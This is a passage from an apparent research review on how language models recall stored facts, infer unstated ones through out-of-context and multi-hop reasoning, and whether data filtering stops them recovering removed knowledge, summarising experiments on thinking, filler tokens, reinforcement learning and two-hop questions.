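By contrast, rewording a question made no detectable difference in any of 104 comparisons, probably because facts on Wikipedia usually also appear elsewhere in different wording.

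### What thinking recovers

In models that developers had trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but did not know directly. For GPT-5, the table gives

21.5 / (21.5 + 12.2) ≈ 64%

Among the facts that a model had not encoded, thinking recovered only about 5–20%. For GPT-5, that figure is

0.8 / (0.8 + 4.0) ≈ 17%

Calderon and colleagues also give the second range as 5–15%, but their profiles support the wider range, since the figure for GPT-5-mini is 19%.

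Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 85% of those from the most-visited. Thinking raised these rates by 20 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

The 5–20% recovery rate rests on very few facts. Thinking recovered about 17 of the roughly 100 facts that GPT-5 had not encoded, and about six of 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. This rate matters most for the question of absent facts, because it might seem to measure how often thinking supplies something that isn't in the weights.

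Some of these facts may already have been in the weights. A model that completes a passage correctly three times out of eight has probably stored something about the fact, but the test counts the fact as not encoded. If GPT-5 had stored all 17, and thinking recovers such overlooked facts at the same 64% rate as the others, then the test overlooked about 27 stored facts. That is little more than 1% of everything GPT-5 had stored, an error rate that even a very accurate test could have.

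The model may also have inferred some answers. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that has not stored where Oasis played its first concert, but recalls that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club where new bands played. Answering "the Boardwalk" from those facts is closer to an educated guess than to a deduction, since Manchester had other clubs. To pass the test, the model has to be right more than half the time on all four questions. Random guesses would rarely achieve this, but a guess based on good clues might, since the model could make the same one every time.

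The researchers conclude that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have stored. They note that inference could also explain some of the contrast, because a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. But their questions each ask about a single stated fact and don't require a chain of deductions, so recall is the simpler explanation.

### Could it be luck?

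In most of the models trained to think, thinking first increased both the number of questions with at least one right answer out of eight and the number with nearly all eight right. A model that thinks first writes something different each time, so its answers may vary more and some may be right by chance, but this would explain only the first increase.

The Gemma 3 models had no such training, so the researchers instead prompted them to reason step by step. With this prompt, the three larger models answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer questions correctly on a consistent basis. The benefit for recall may therefore depend on training a model to think, although the model families also differ in size, data and other ways.

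Gekhman and colleagues, in *Thinking to Recall*, isolated the effect of reasoning by using models whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing the weights. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 questions. One was SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from the SimpleQA quiz. The other came from EntityQuestions and covered the same kinds of fact as *Inside-Out*: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

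Reasoning raised pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts, for every model and on both sets. The gap often widened as k rose to 100, and for Qwen3-32B reasoning nearly doubled the score in some cases. To summarise each pair of curves in one number, the researchers calculated the relative gain at every k and took a weighted average:

Ω = Σ k × Gₖ / Σ k, where Gₖ = (pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without

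The sums run from k = 1 to k = 100, so the gain at 100 attempts counts a hundred times as much as the gain at one. By this measure, reasoning helped the less capable models more. We would expect this if those models had stored answers that they rarely produced directly.

Reasoning could also help by breaking a complicated question into steps. However, the researchers found no sign that it helped more with the SimpleQA-Verified questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than with the simple ones. Only about 10% of the questions have such a label, so the comparison is imprecise, but it does not support the idea that the gains come from splitting questions up.

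Reasoning may lead a model to try a wider range of guesses, so better recall may not explain all of a large gain at 100 attempts. Wider guessing is a weaker explanation for the gain on a single attempt. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-attempt accuracy rose from about 21% to 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 46% to 57% on EntityQuestions.

### Extra computation

Reasoning helps partly because it adds tokens between the question and the answer, regardless of what those tokens contain. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of processing for each token. With more tokens, it can do more processing before it answers.

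To test this, Gekhman and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason about a question, then replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler in its context, the model's accuracy on a single attempt was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. On EntityQuestions, it was 55.4%, compared with 45.7%.

To test whether reasoning mode alone improved the model's performance, the researchers also tried the filler sentence just once in that mode. The model consistently did worse than with the long version, so the length of the filler must have made the difference. Asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, for example, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and was also wrong with the short filler, but gave the correct year, 2018, with the long filler. Its original reasoning had also reached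 2018, although that reasoning did little more than restate the question and plan a web search that the model could not carry out.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a similar effect in DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model. With filler, its accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions that require both recalling a fact and doing a sum, such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death.

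On SimpleQA-Verified, Gemini's results improved with up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and got worse at 4,096 and beyond. No amount of filler matched the pass@k scores of real reasoning. On a single attempt, though, the 26.2% and 55.4% with filler were close to the 27.9% and 56.9% with real reasoning on nearly the same questions. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more for answers that the model reaches only after many attempts.

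### Related facts as cues

The reasoning rarely contained step-by-step deductions. More often, the model listed possible answers or recalled facts on the same topic. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that these related facts made the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. It resembles priming in people, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

They extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written in each piece of reasoning. They removed any that only repeated the question, along with every statement that linked the correct answer, or the model's own final answer, to the question. They then had the model answer again with the remaining facts, supplied either as extra context with reasoning switched off or in place of its reasoning. For comparison, they gave it meaningless text of about the same length instead.

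The facts helped considerably more than the meaningless text in both versions, so extra computation does not explain all of the benefit. On EntityQuestions, the short list of facts alone produced pass@k scores as high as the full reasoning.

The filter allowed the right answer to remain in the list if it appeared in some other connection. In that case the model may only have had to recognize the answer among the names listed, which takes much less information than producing it. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The list then helped less, but still more than meaningless text did. So recognition explains some of the benefit, but related facts also helped the model produce an answer that was not in its context.

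One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered Jitari Malla, which is wrong. With reasoning, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed Birendra's entry from that list and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off, and it still answered Birendra. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

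The list may have helped because a model that has the first nine kings in its context only needs to recall who came next. The histories it was trained on presumably name the kings in order many times, but probably mention less often that Birendra was the tenth. The earlier names gave the model a cue that training had linked to the answer, much as a verse number lets a model find the previous verse of the Bible.

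### When the recalled facts are false

A model that supplies its own cues can also mislead itself. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact in 100 pieces of reasoning per question. They compared reasoning in which every fact was correct with reasoning that contained at least one false fact:

| Final answers correct | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
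|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, even if neither caused the other. The researchers therefore also compared reasoning with false facts to reasoning with correct facts within each question, using questions with at least ten examples of each. They plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after correct ones and fitted a line. The slope should be 1 if false facts made no difference, but the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

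This evidence is weaker than it looks. With as few as ten examples per question, the measured accuracy after correct facts varies a good deal by chance, which would flatten the line somewhat even if false facts did no harm. The researchers also did not insert false facts into otherwise identical reasoning to see whether the answers changed. The audit therefore shows that false facts and wrong answers are correlated, but not how much of the correlation is causal.

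The connection may still be useful. When the researchers used their existing samples to simulate keeping only reasoning that states some facts and gets them all right, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A checker with web search could look up the answer itself, so they suggest using such checks during training to reward models for recalling true facts.

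### Training models to search their own memory

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models to reason on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. Several researchers have applied the same method to recall. The model attempts trivia questions without web access, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a right answer. In an early version, *SSRL* (2025), the model acts as its own search engine, drawing the information it needs from its weights.

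*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that existing models don't reason about factual questions as well as they could. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 60.1% to 61.2% on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The model already reasoned before answering even without this instruction, and the instruction did not improve its performance on math problems.

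They then trained the model on TriviaQA questions with a reward that depended almost entirely on the final answer. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on other TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful reasoning helped less, raising its TriviaQA accuracy to 63.8%.

The reasoning doesn't clearly show what the model had learned. It was slightly longer on average after training, but Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in it. Often the right name just appeared sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model's reasoning mentioned Rabindranath Tagore before settling on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" immediately.

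Reinforcement learning can improve recall without any reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly. They removed every test question that concerned the same fact as a training question, so the models could not have learned the test answers from the rewards. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 rose from 30% to 46%, OLMo 2 from 23% to 37% and Qwen2.5 from 21% to 34%. Prompting the original models to reason step by step helped less, and less consistently.

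To find out where these gains came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the Natural Questions test questions that a model originally got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those whose right answer appeared 9 to 16 times in the samples, and 6–13% of those whose right answer never appeared. An answer with a probability of 1% fails to appear in 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time, so the model may have been able to produce many of these missing answers, but only rarely. The pass@k scores suggest the same. The trained models did as well in one or two attempts as the original ones did in 16 or 32, but the gap was substantially smaller when both had 256 attempts.

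Yang and colleagues conclude that training made existing answers more likely to come first and added no new facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and reports gains on common facts that the models could not previously state.

The method works only if the model sometimes produces a right answer to reward. SimpleQA is so difficult that the three models in *Beyond Reasoning* began with scores of 4–5%, and training on it produced no real improvement. Ma and Hewitt trained on easier questions and tested on SimpleQA, where the score rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

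The reward can also teach a model things that aren't true, because rewarding a correct answer also reinforces any false statements the model wrote on the way to it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured this in six open models. They took false statements from reasoning that had led to a correct answer and made each one an option in a multiple-choice question. After training on that reasoning, the models chose the false statement more often, by 4.8 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.2 points for false statements the models had written about questions outside their training set.

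Whether the model later retracted the statement made almost no difference. This is a test of recognition, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a false statement from a list does not mean the model would produce it unprompted. But they also found that the models assigned these statements a higher probability after training.

An answer key used to reward a model can teach it a fact that the developer filtered out of its training data. Suppose a filter has removed the title of Hedda Brunvoll's symphony, but the developer later rewards the model for right answers to a quiz that asks for it. If the model happens to guess *Winter Ferries*, the reward makes it more likely to give that title again. It would then have learned the title from the quiz, but someone who tested it afterwards might think it had worked the title out.

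### Facts that the model never read

None of these experiments removed a fact from a model's training text and tested whether thinking could recover it. The questions are about people, places and works described on the web, so a model trained on the web has probably read most of the answers. The results are therefore good evidence that thinking helps a model find a stored answer, but they don't show that it can produce one that isn't stored.

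The 5–20% recovery rate for facts that a model had not encoded probably overstates how many filtered facts thinking would recover. Those facts come from Wikipedia, which developers almost always include in training data, so the models were very probably trained on them but did not learn them well enough to pass the test. That training can leave partial knowledge for thinking to build on, whereas complete filtering leaves none.

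Chain of thought may also recover more in a filtered subject than it did here, because WikiProfile deliberately leaves out facts that someone could guess, so the model had few clues to reason from. A filter that removes a dangerous procedure but keeps the surrounding chemistry may leave much better clues. The figure could be too high or too low for a filtered subject, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

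Priming also requires less of the related facts than inference does, because they only need some connection to a stored answer to prime it, whereas inferring an absent answer requires facts that imply it or at least make it likely. The names of the first nine kings of Nepal helped Gemini recall the tenth, Birendra, but a model that had never read about Birendra couldn't infer his name from the other nine.

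## Can a model infer an unstated fact from related facts in its training data?

A language model can sometimes infer a fact that no training document states, even without writing out its reasoning. It does this best when the fact connects two things it has already learned. In the clearest experiment, models trained on thousands of distances from a city identified only by a number could identify the city as Paris. Combining several facts learned separately is harder for models, although the best models of 2026 do this far better than earlier ones.

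### Deduction, induction and abduction

Evans notes that in out-of-context reasoning, a model may combine facts while it computes an answer, or it may do part of the reasoning during training, as it finds a compact way to fit many documents at once.

A deductive conclusion must be true if its premises are. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes models that learned statements such as a < b and b < c in training and then had to judge whether a < c. They mostly did better than chance, but not consistently.

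In induction, a model infers a pattern from many observations, as when it identifies a city from its distances to other cities. In abduction, it infers the most plausible explanation for what it observes, such as rain for a wet lawn, or a sprinkler if the day has been dry. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model that had read descriptions of invented chatbots could identify which one had written a few replies in German.

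### A city identified only by a number

The main experiment in *Connecting the Dots* censored a city's identity in the training documents but left distances as hints.

The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a random number, such as City 50337 for Paris. Each training document gave the distance or compass direction between one of these hidden cities and a known one. For example, one document gave the distance between City 50337 and Santiago as 11,800 kilometres. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden city, so the model couldn't pick up the name of a neighbour. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance. Each hidden city had 5,045 documents.

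The distance between City 50337 and a known city places City 50337 somewhere on a circle. A second distance usually narrows this to two points, and a third shows which is correct. Somebody with a globe could therefore roughly locate City 50337 from three documents, each giving one such distance, but not from any one of them alone.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ten times, with different code numbers and wordings each time. They then asked the models about the hidden cities, with none of the documents in the context and no chain of thought allowed. The models gave the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick a common food in the city from five dishes, four of which came from nearby countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. The training documents never mentioned food, so the models had to combine the city's identity with facts about its country from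 earlier training.

A model might often answer "Paris" regardless of which number it sees. For the open questions, the researchers therefore used as a baseline how often the model gave each right answer when asked about a random hidden city. A model that always named one of the five cities, without knowing which was which, would score 20% on this baseline. For multiple choice, the baseline was the original model's score. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both baselines.

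The instructions with every document explained that a GPS company gives each city an ID, so the models did not have to infer that City 50337 stood for a real city.

### Coins, functions and hidden variables

Four other tasks tested whether the result depended on geography. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Task | What the training documents gave | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
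| Coins | Single flips of four coins | Which way each coin was biased, and how strongly | Often right about the direction, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names | The definition of each function | Right for most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions, with no names | Which two of five functions had produced them | Poor, but above the baseline |
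| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | The value of each hidden variable | 80% probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

The coin task requires a model to combine many documents, because it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% accuracy whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. When asked which of these two biases a coin had, every model preferred 80%. But models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly, and this difference was enough to classify 22 of the 24 models correctly.

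With functions, the models often defined x − 1 correctly but showed no sign of having worked out x + 5, which they tended to define as x + 2 or x + 3. They could also find the input that produced a given output, although the training data always gave the input first. This does not necessarily contradict the reversal curse, because the models already knew how to invert a function and did not have to recall an arbitrary pair backwards. On questions that combined two of the hidden functions, the models beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when applying one function after the other, and by 20 when adding or subtracting them.

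The researchers also tried placing up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's context instead of fine-tuning it. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on every task, and no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and parity problems. In the reversal experiments, by contrast, models did much better with the facts in context than after fine-tuning on them. Those questions needed only one or two stated facts, while these tasks required the model to combine many measurements and answer immediately. The researchers did not let the model reason in writing about the documents, which might have helped it considerably.

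GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, but the researchers concluded in 2024 that current models were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way. In the experiments, every training document was a clue, and most were about something with its own label. On the web, clues to a censored fact would be scattered among a much larger amount of irrelevant text and might not refer to their subject by one consistent name.

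### The model already knew Paris

GPT-3.5 had already been trained on a great deal of text about Paris, and fine-tuning on the distances led it to connect a new label with that knowledge. The cities were chosen deliberately, because in earlier trials models had named Istanbul instead of Ankara, even when the documents gave distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling it from a small French city. They evidently had a strong tendency to name famous places, which the distances did not always overcome.

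Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what training changes inside the network. They repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. When they confined these to one layer, the additions had nearly the same effect at every token. If h is the layer's activity, the trained model used approximately

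h + c × v

where v is a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, and c sets its strength. The researchers then skipped LoRA and trained only a vector, which they added whenever the model read the code name. On these tasks it worked as well as the fine-tuned model or better.

This supports the view that the model is using a concept it already has. A single vector is too small to store facts about Tokyo's cuisine and history, so if adding one lets a model answer questions about Tokyo, the answers must come from the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues propose that training steers the model towards an existing representation that other parts of the network can already use.

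The vector for a hidden London usually did not resemble the difference between the network's activity on "London" and on the code name, although one would expect it to. Repeated training runs also produced quite different vectors that all worked. The model failed almost completely to identify the cities or define the functions when it was trained with LoRA on every layer, which is the more common method.

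A similar process may let a model infer its own persona. Wang and colleagues also examined a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models learned to choose the riskier option in many scenarios, though no document identified the risky option. When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as risk-taking. A single vector again reproduced the effect. In a model trained to choose safe options, the vector pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages. No document described the persona, but the model had already learned the concept of caution.

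Whether a model can infer a missing fact therefore depends heavily on what the filter leaves in the training data. Suppose a filter deletes every sentence that connects Hedda Brunvoll with *Winter Ferries* but leaves reviews that discuss the symphony without naming its composer. The model still learns about both Brunvoll and the symphony, and enough clues might lead it to connect them. If the filter also deletes the reviews, the model has no concept of the symphony for training to link to her.

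Models can also infer something that is not a single familiar thing. They worked out the function x + 883 from its inputs and outputs, although they had probably seen little or nothing about that function. They did know about addition and the number 883. Building a whole missing method out of familiar parts is a much larger task, and attempts to make models reinvent removed knowledge test it more directly.

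### Which chatbot wrote this?

In the abduction experiment, Imran and colleagues invented or borrowed three chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no examples of the behaviour. They then showed the model a conversation in which it appeared to have already replied a few times in one of these styles, and asked for its name.

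GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies, and did so at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies. It did not reliably identify itself as Albatross or Axolotl, and replies full of vowels even made it less likely to say Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. The researchers suspect that the ability appears only in larger models, but one success across two models is slim evidence.

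In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words beginning with vowels. A model first trained on the descriptions reached 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while a model without that training needed all seven. The first model also called itself Axolotl more often in the early rounds, then less often as training continued. The descriptions apparently made the behaviour easier to learn, but it's unclear whether this was because the model inferred which chatbot it was supposed to be.

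### The same process produces false conclusions

A model can fill in unstated facts wrongly. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught five open models about invented people. The training text gave both a home city and a language, such as Paris and French, for a fifth of the people, and only the city for the rest. The models then had to supply the missing language.

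The researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability each model gave them, counting from zero. If a model ranked the five languages above the other answers but in random order, the right one would have an average rank of 2. For all five models, its average rank was between 0 and 0.13. The researchers also tested four sets of invented associations, including one between countries and programming languages. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and association, the average rank was still better than 2. As few as four examples per group were enough, so a model trained on text about a few Parisians who program in Java may infer that another Parisian does too.

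To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a network with one layer. If a single grid of weights connects people to their attributes, as in the table that Zhu and colleagues used to explain the reversal curse, the network learns each person's language separately and infers nothing about anybody else. Real transformers use the product of two grids. Training then favours solutions in which the combined grid W has a small nuclear norm,

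‖W‖* = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ

where each σ measures the strength of one independent pattern in the grid. Keeping this sum small encourages the network to reuse a few patterns for many people. Somebody who shares a city with the French speakers therefore tends to get their language as well, whether or not the city has anything to do with it.

Real associations were easier to learn than invented ones, probably because they agreed with what the models had learned in pretraining. That knowledge gives some protection against false inferences, but filtering the training data would remove part of it in the very subject where a user might want the model to infer something. Unless the user can test the model's conclusion, they can't tell whether it is a rediscovered fact or a false inference, such as that a Parisian loves Java.

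### Joining two separately learned facts

Two-hop questions test deduction most directly, but real facts are poor test material because a training document may already state the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing 693 married people, their spouses and the spouses' birthplaces. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the model where Russ's spouse was born.

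They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on all the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn how to combine such facts. They tested the models on the other 243 sets.

With a chain of thought, the models usually wrote Hay's name and then gave the right city. Without one, all four did no better than chance, although they could recall each separate fact almost perfectly. The two open models also gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken at random from the other answers.

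One possible cause is the order in which a network stores facts. The layers work in sequence, so if the model retrieves Hay's name in a late layer but stores her birthplace in an early one, it is too late to look up the city. But chance alone should put the facts in the right order about half the time, which would give an accuracy of around 50%, not zero. The researchers still tried forcing the right order by training the first kind of fact only in early layers and the second only in later ones. They also tried rewarding the network for representing the spouse internally, but neither change helped.

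The models could sometimes answer directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when one of the facts came from pretraining. For instance, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. The food question in the city experiment also combines a newly learned fact, the identity of City 50337, with a fact from pretraining about French food.

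Balesni and colleagues suspect that learning to produce Hay's name does not teach a model to recall another fact from that name. This closely matches the conjecture that networks read and write concepts with different features. Writing the name solves the problem because the model can then read it. Scala may avoid the problem because the model read and wrote that word many times in many contexts during pretraining, whereas Hay appears in just two facts. Balesni and colleagues did not test this explanation.

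### Newer models without a chain of thought

Models' success at combining real facts varies with the type of term that connects them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose first and last terms might have appeared together in training. The best models correctly answered 80% of the remaining questions when the connecting term was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

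Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions from facts that people rarely combine, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Guessing a common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

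The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler raised Gemini's score on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%, and filler also helped other models recall single facts. Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and may have missed some hidden reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, goes further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 puzzles and compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one group of puzzles, the model had to find the inventor after whom a capital's airport is named, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. The versions differ in how they identify the capital:

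| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

With only 20 or 50 attempts at each version, the gap between 70% and 62% could be chance, but the fall from 62% to 20% is too large for that. Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, so the fall must come from the extra step before answering. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

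Astra's network passes its activity through some layers more than once. Subramani suspects that this gives it several chances to look up a fact, which would solve the problem of finding Hay's name too late. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra also scored 100% on chains of up to ten look-ups, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. That test measures abstract reasoning, not knowledge, so recalling the facts may now limit Astra more than following the chain does.

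Models' unwritten reasoning has also improved on tasks other than such puzzles. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of task that models can complete without a chain of thought had doubled roughly every year. But newer models are not always better at joining facts, and Opus 4 scored higher than its successor Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's questions. Longer chains of facts may also be harder to learn. When Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, the number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially.

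### Why recognizing the premises may not be enough

Writing the steps down removes the need to do everything at once, but the model then has to produce every premise itself. If it recalls each of n premises with probability r, and the recalls are independent, then

P(all n premises) = rⁿ

With four premises that the model recalls 80% of the time each, all four appear in 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of attempts. The loss grows quickly as recall gets weaker or the argument gets longer:

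| Chance of recalling each premise | Two premises | Four premises | Eight premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

A model that only recognizes the premises may be far below the bottom row. The model in the earlier example produced the title *Winter Ferries* in only 0.8% of attempts. If a model knew each of four premises only that well, it would write all four about once in 276 million attempts, but it would still score 73% on a multiple-choice test of the same facts.

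The model also has to choose what to recall. To find the title of Brunvoll's symphony, it has to recall facts about the first performance rather than, say, her teachers. If it chooses the right premise 90% of the time at each step, and then recalls it 80% of the time, its chance of assembling all four premises falls from 41% to (0.9 × 0.8)⁴ ≈ 27%.

Treating recall of the four premises as independent is a simplification. The model could have all four anywhere from 20% of the time, if the failures never coincide, to 80% of the time, if the same attempts fail on every premise. Facts from the same page probably tend to be recalled or missed together, and recalling one fact can make the next easier to recall. But a false premise could also cause errors in the rest of the derivation.

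Retries help if recall fails by chance. Five attempts at the whole argument give a 93% chance that at least one contains all four premises. Retrying each premise separately is more efficient, since two tries at each one give (1 − 0.2²)⁴ ≈ 85%, compared with 65% for two tries at the whole argument. But 80% recall could also mean that the model always produces four fifths of such facts and never produces the rest. In that case it can recall all the premises for only 41% of four-premise arguments, however many times it retries.

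Retries also leave the model with several derivations and no indication of which is sound, so it needs a checker. Recognition can be useful here. Suppose the model accepts 90% of the right premises it writes and 10% of the wrong ones, and tries again whenever it rejects one. The share of accepted premises that are right rises from 80% to

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 97%

and all four are right about 90% of the time. The same checker does almost nothing for the model that produces each premise in 0.8% of attempts, since all four accepted premises would be right about twice in 100,000 derivations. The 90% is also optimistic, because models gained so little from filtering their own factual answers in the tests by Song and colleagues. Testing the final conclusion by measurement avoids this problem.

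Supplying premises has a more predictable effect. If a user or a search tool provides two of the four, the chance that the model has them all rises from 41% to 64%, and with three it rises to 80%. Supplying all four removes the need for recall. Greenblatt similarly gave Opus 4.5 tables containing every fact it might need, along with many it did not. When the question and tables were repeated in the prompt, the model correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones without a chain of thought.

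## Have models worked out knowledge that was removed or never supplied?

Language models have produced facts that no training document states, most clearly in mathematics, where they helped answer open questions in 2026. They have done much worse when researchers removed a known idea, or chose one published after a model's training data ended, and asked the model to find it. The difference seems to depend on how far the remaining facts determine the answer and how easily the model can check its attempts.

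### How much discovery theory allows

Kalai and Vempala's theorem implies that a model can almost never work out arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that were missing from its training data. Under the theorem, a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of training statements that occur only once. The proof assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If one unseen statement in a million is true, only about a millionth of the probability that a model gives to unseen statements can fall on true ones, however the developer trains it.

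Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption of equal likelihood for their frontier of plausible but unsettled statements, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true. For whatever the model generates from the frontier, the expected ratio of truths to falsehoods therefore satisfies

α / (1 − α) ≤ discoveries / falsehoods ≤ β / (1 − β)

If α is 10% and β is 50%, the model generates between one and nine falsehoods for each discovery, on average. The same reasoning gives a ceiling on discovery, meaning the probability that a statement the model generates is a true one from the frontier:

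discovery ≤ β × (once-seen share + calibration error + sampling error)

Suppose that no frontier statement has more than an even chance of being true, that 20% of the training statements occur once, and that calibration error is 2%. Ignoring sampling error, discoveries can make up at most

0.5 × (0.20 + 0.02) = 11%

of the model's output. Uzunoglu and colleagues also derive a floor, which depends on α and on how much of the model's unseen output falls outside the frontier. If α is 10% and half of that output falls outside, the floor is about 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.9%.

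A range from 0.9% to 11% is too wide to predict much, and the researchers acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice. The ceiling also rises as calibration gets worse, and would be 40% with a calibration error of 60%. The ceiling describes unchecked output, so a model that rarely makes discoveries could still be useful to someone who can easily discard its mistakes.

Neither the ceiling nor the floor applies directly to a subject filtered from the training data. The share of statements that appear only once in a sample estimates how much of the source the sample missed. A filter changes the source itself, so the share in the remaining text doesn't estimate how much the filter removed.

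### New materials and DNA edits

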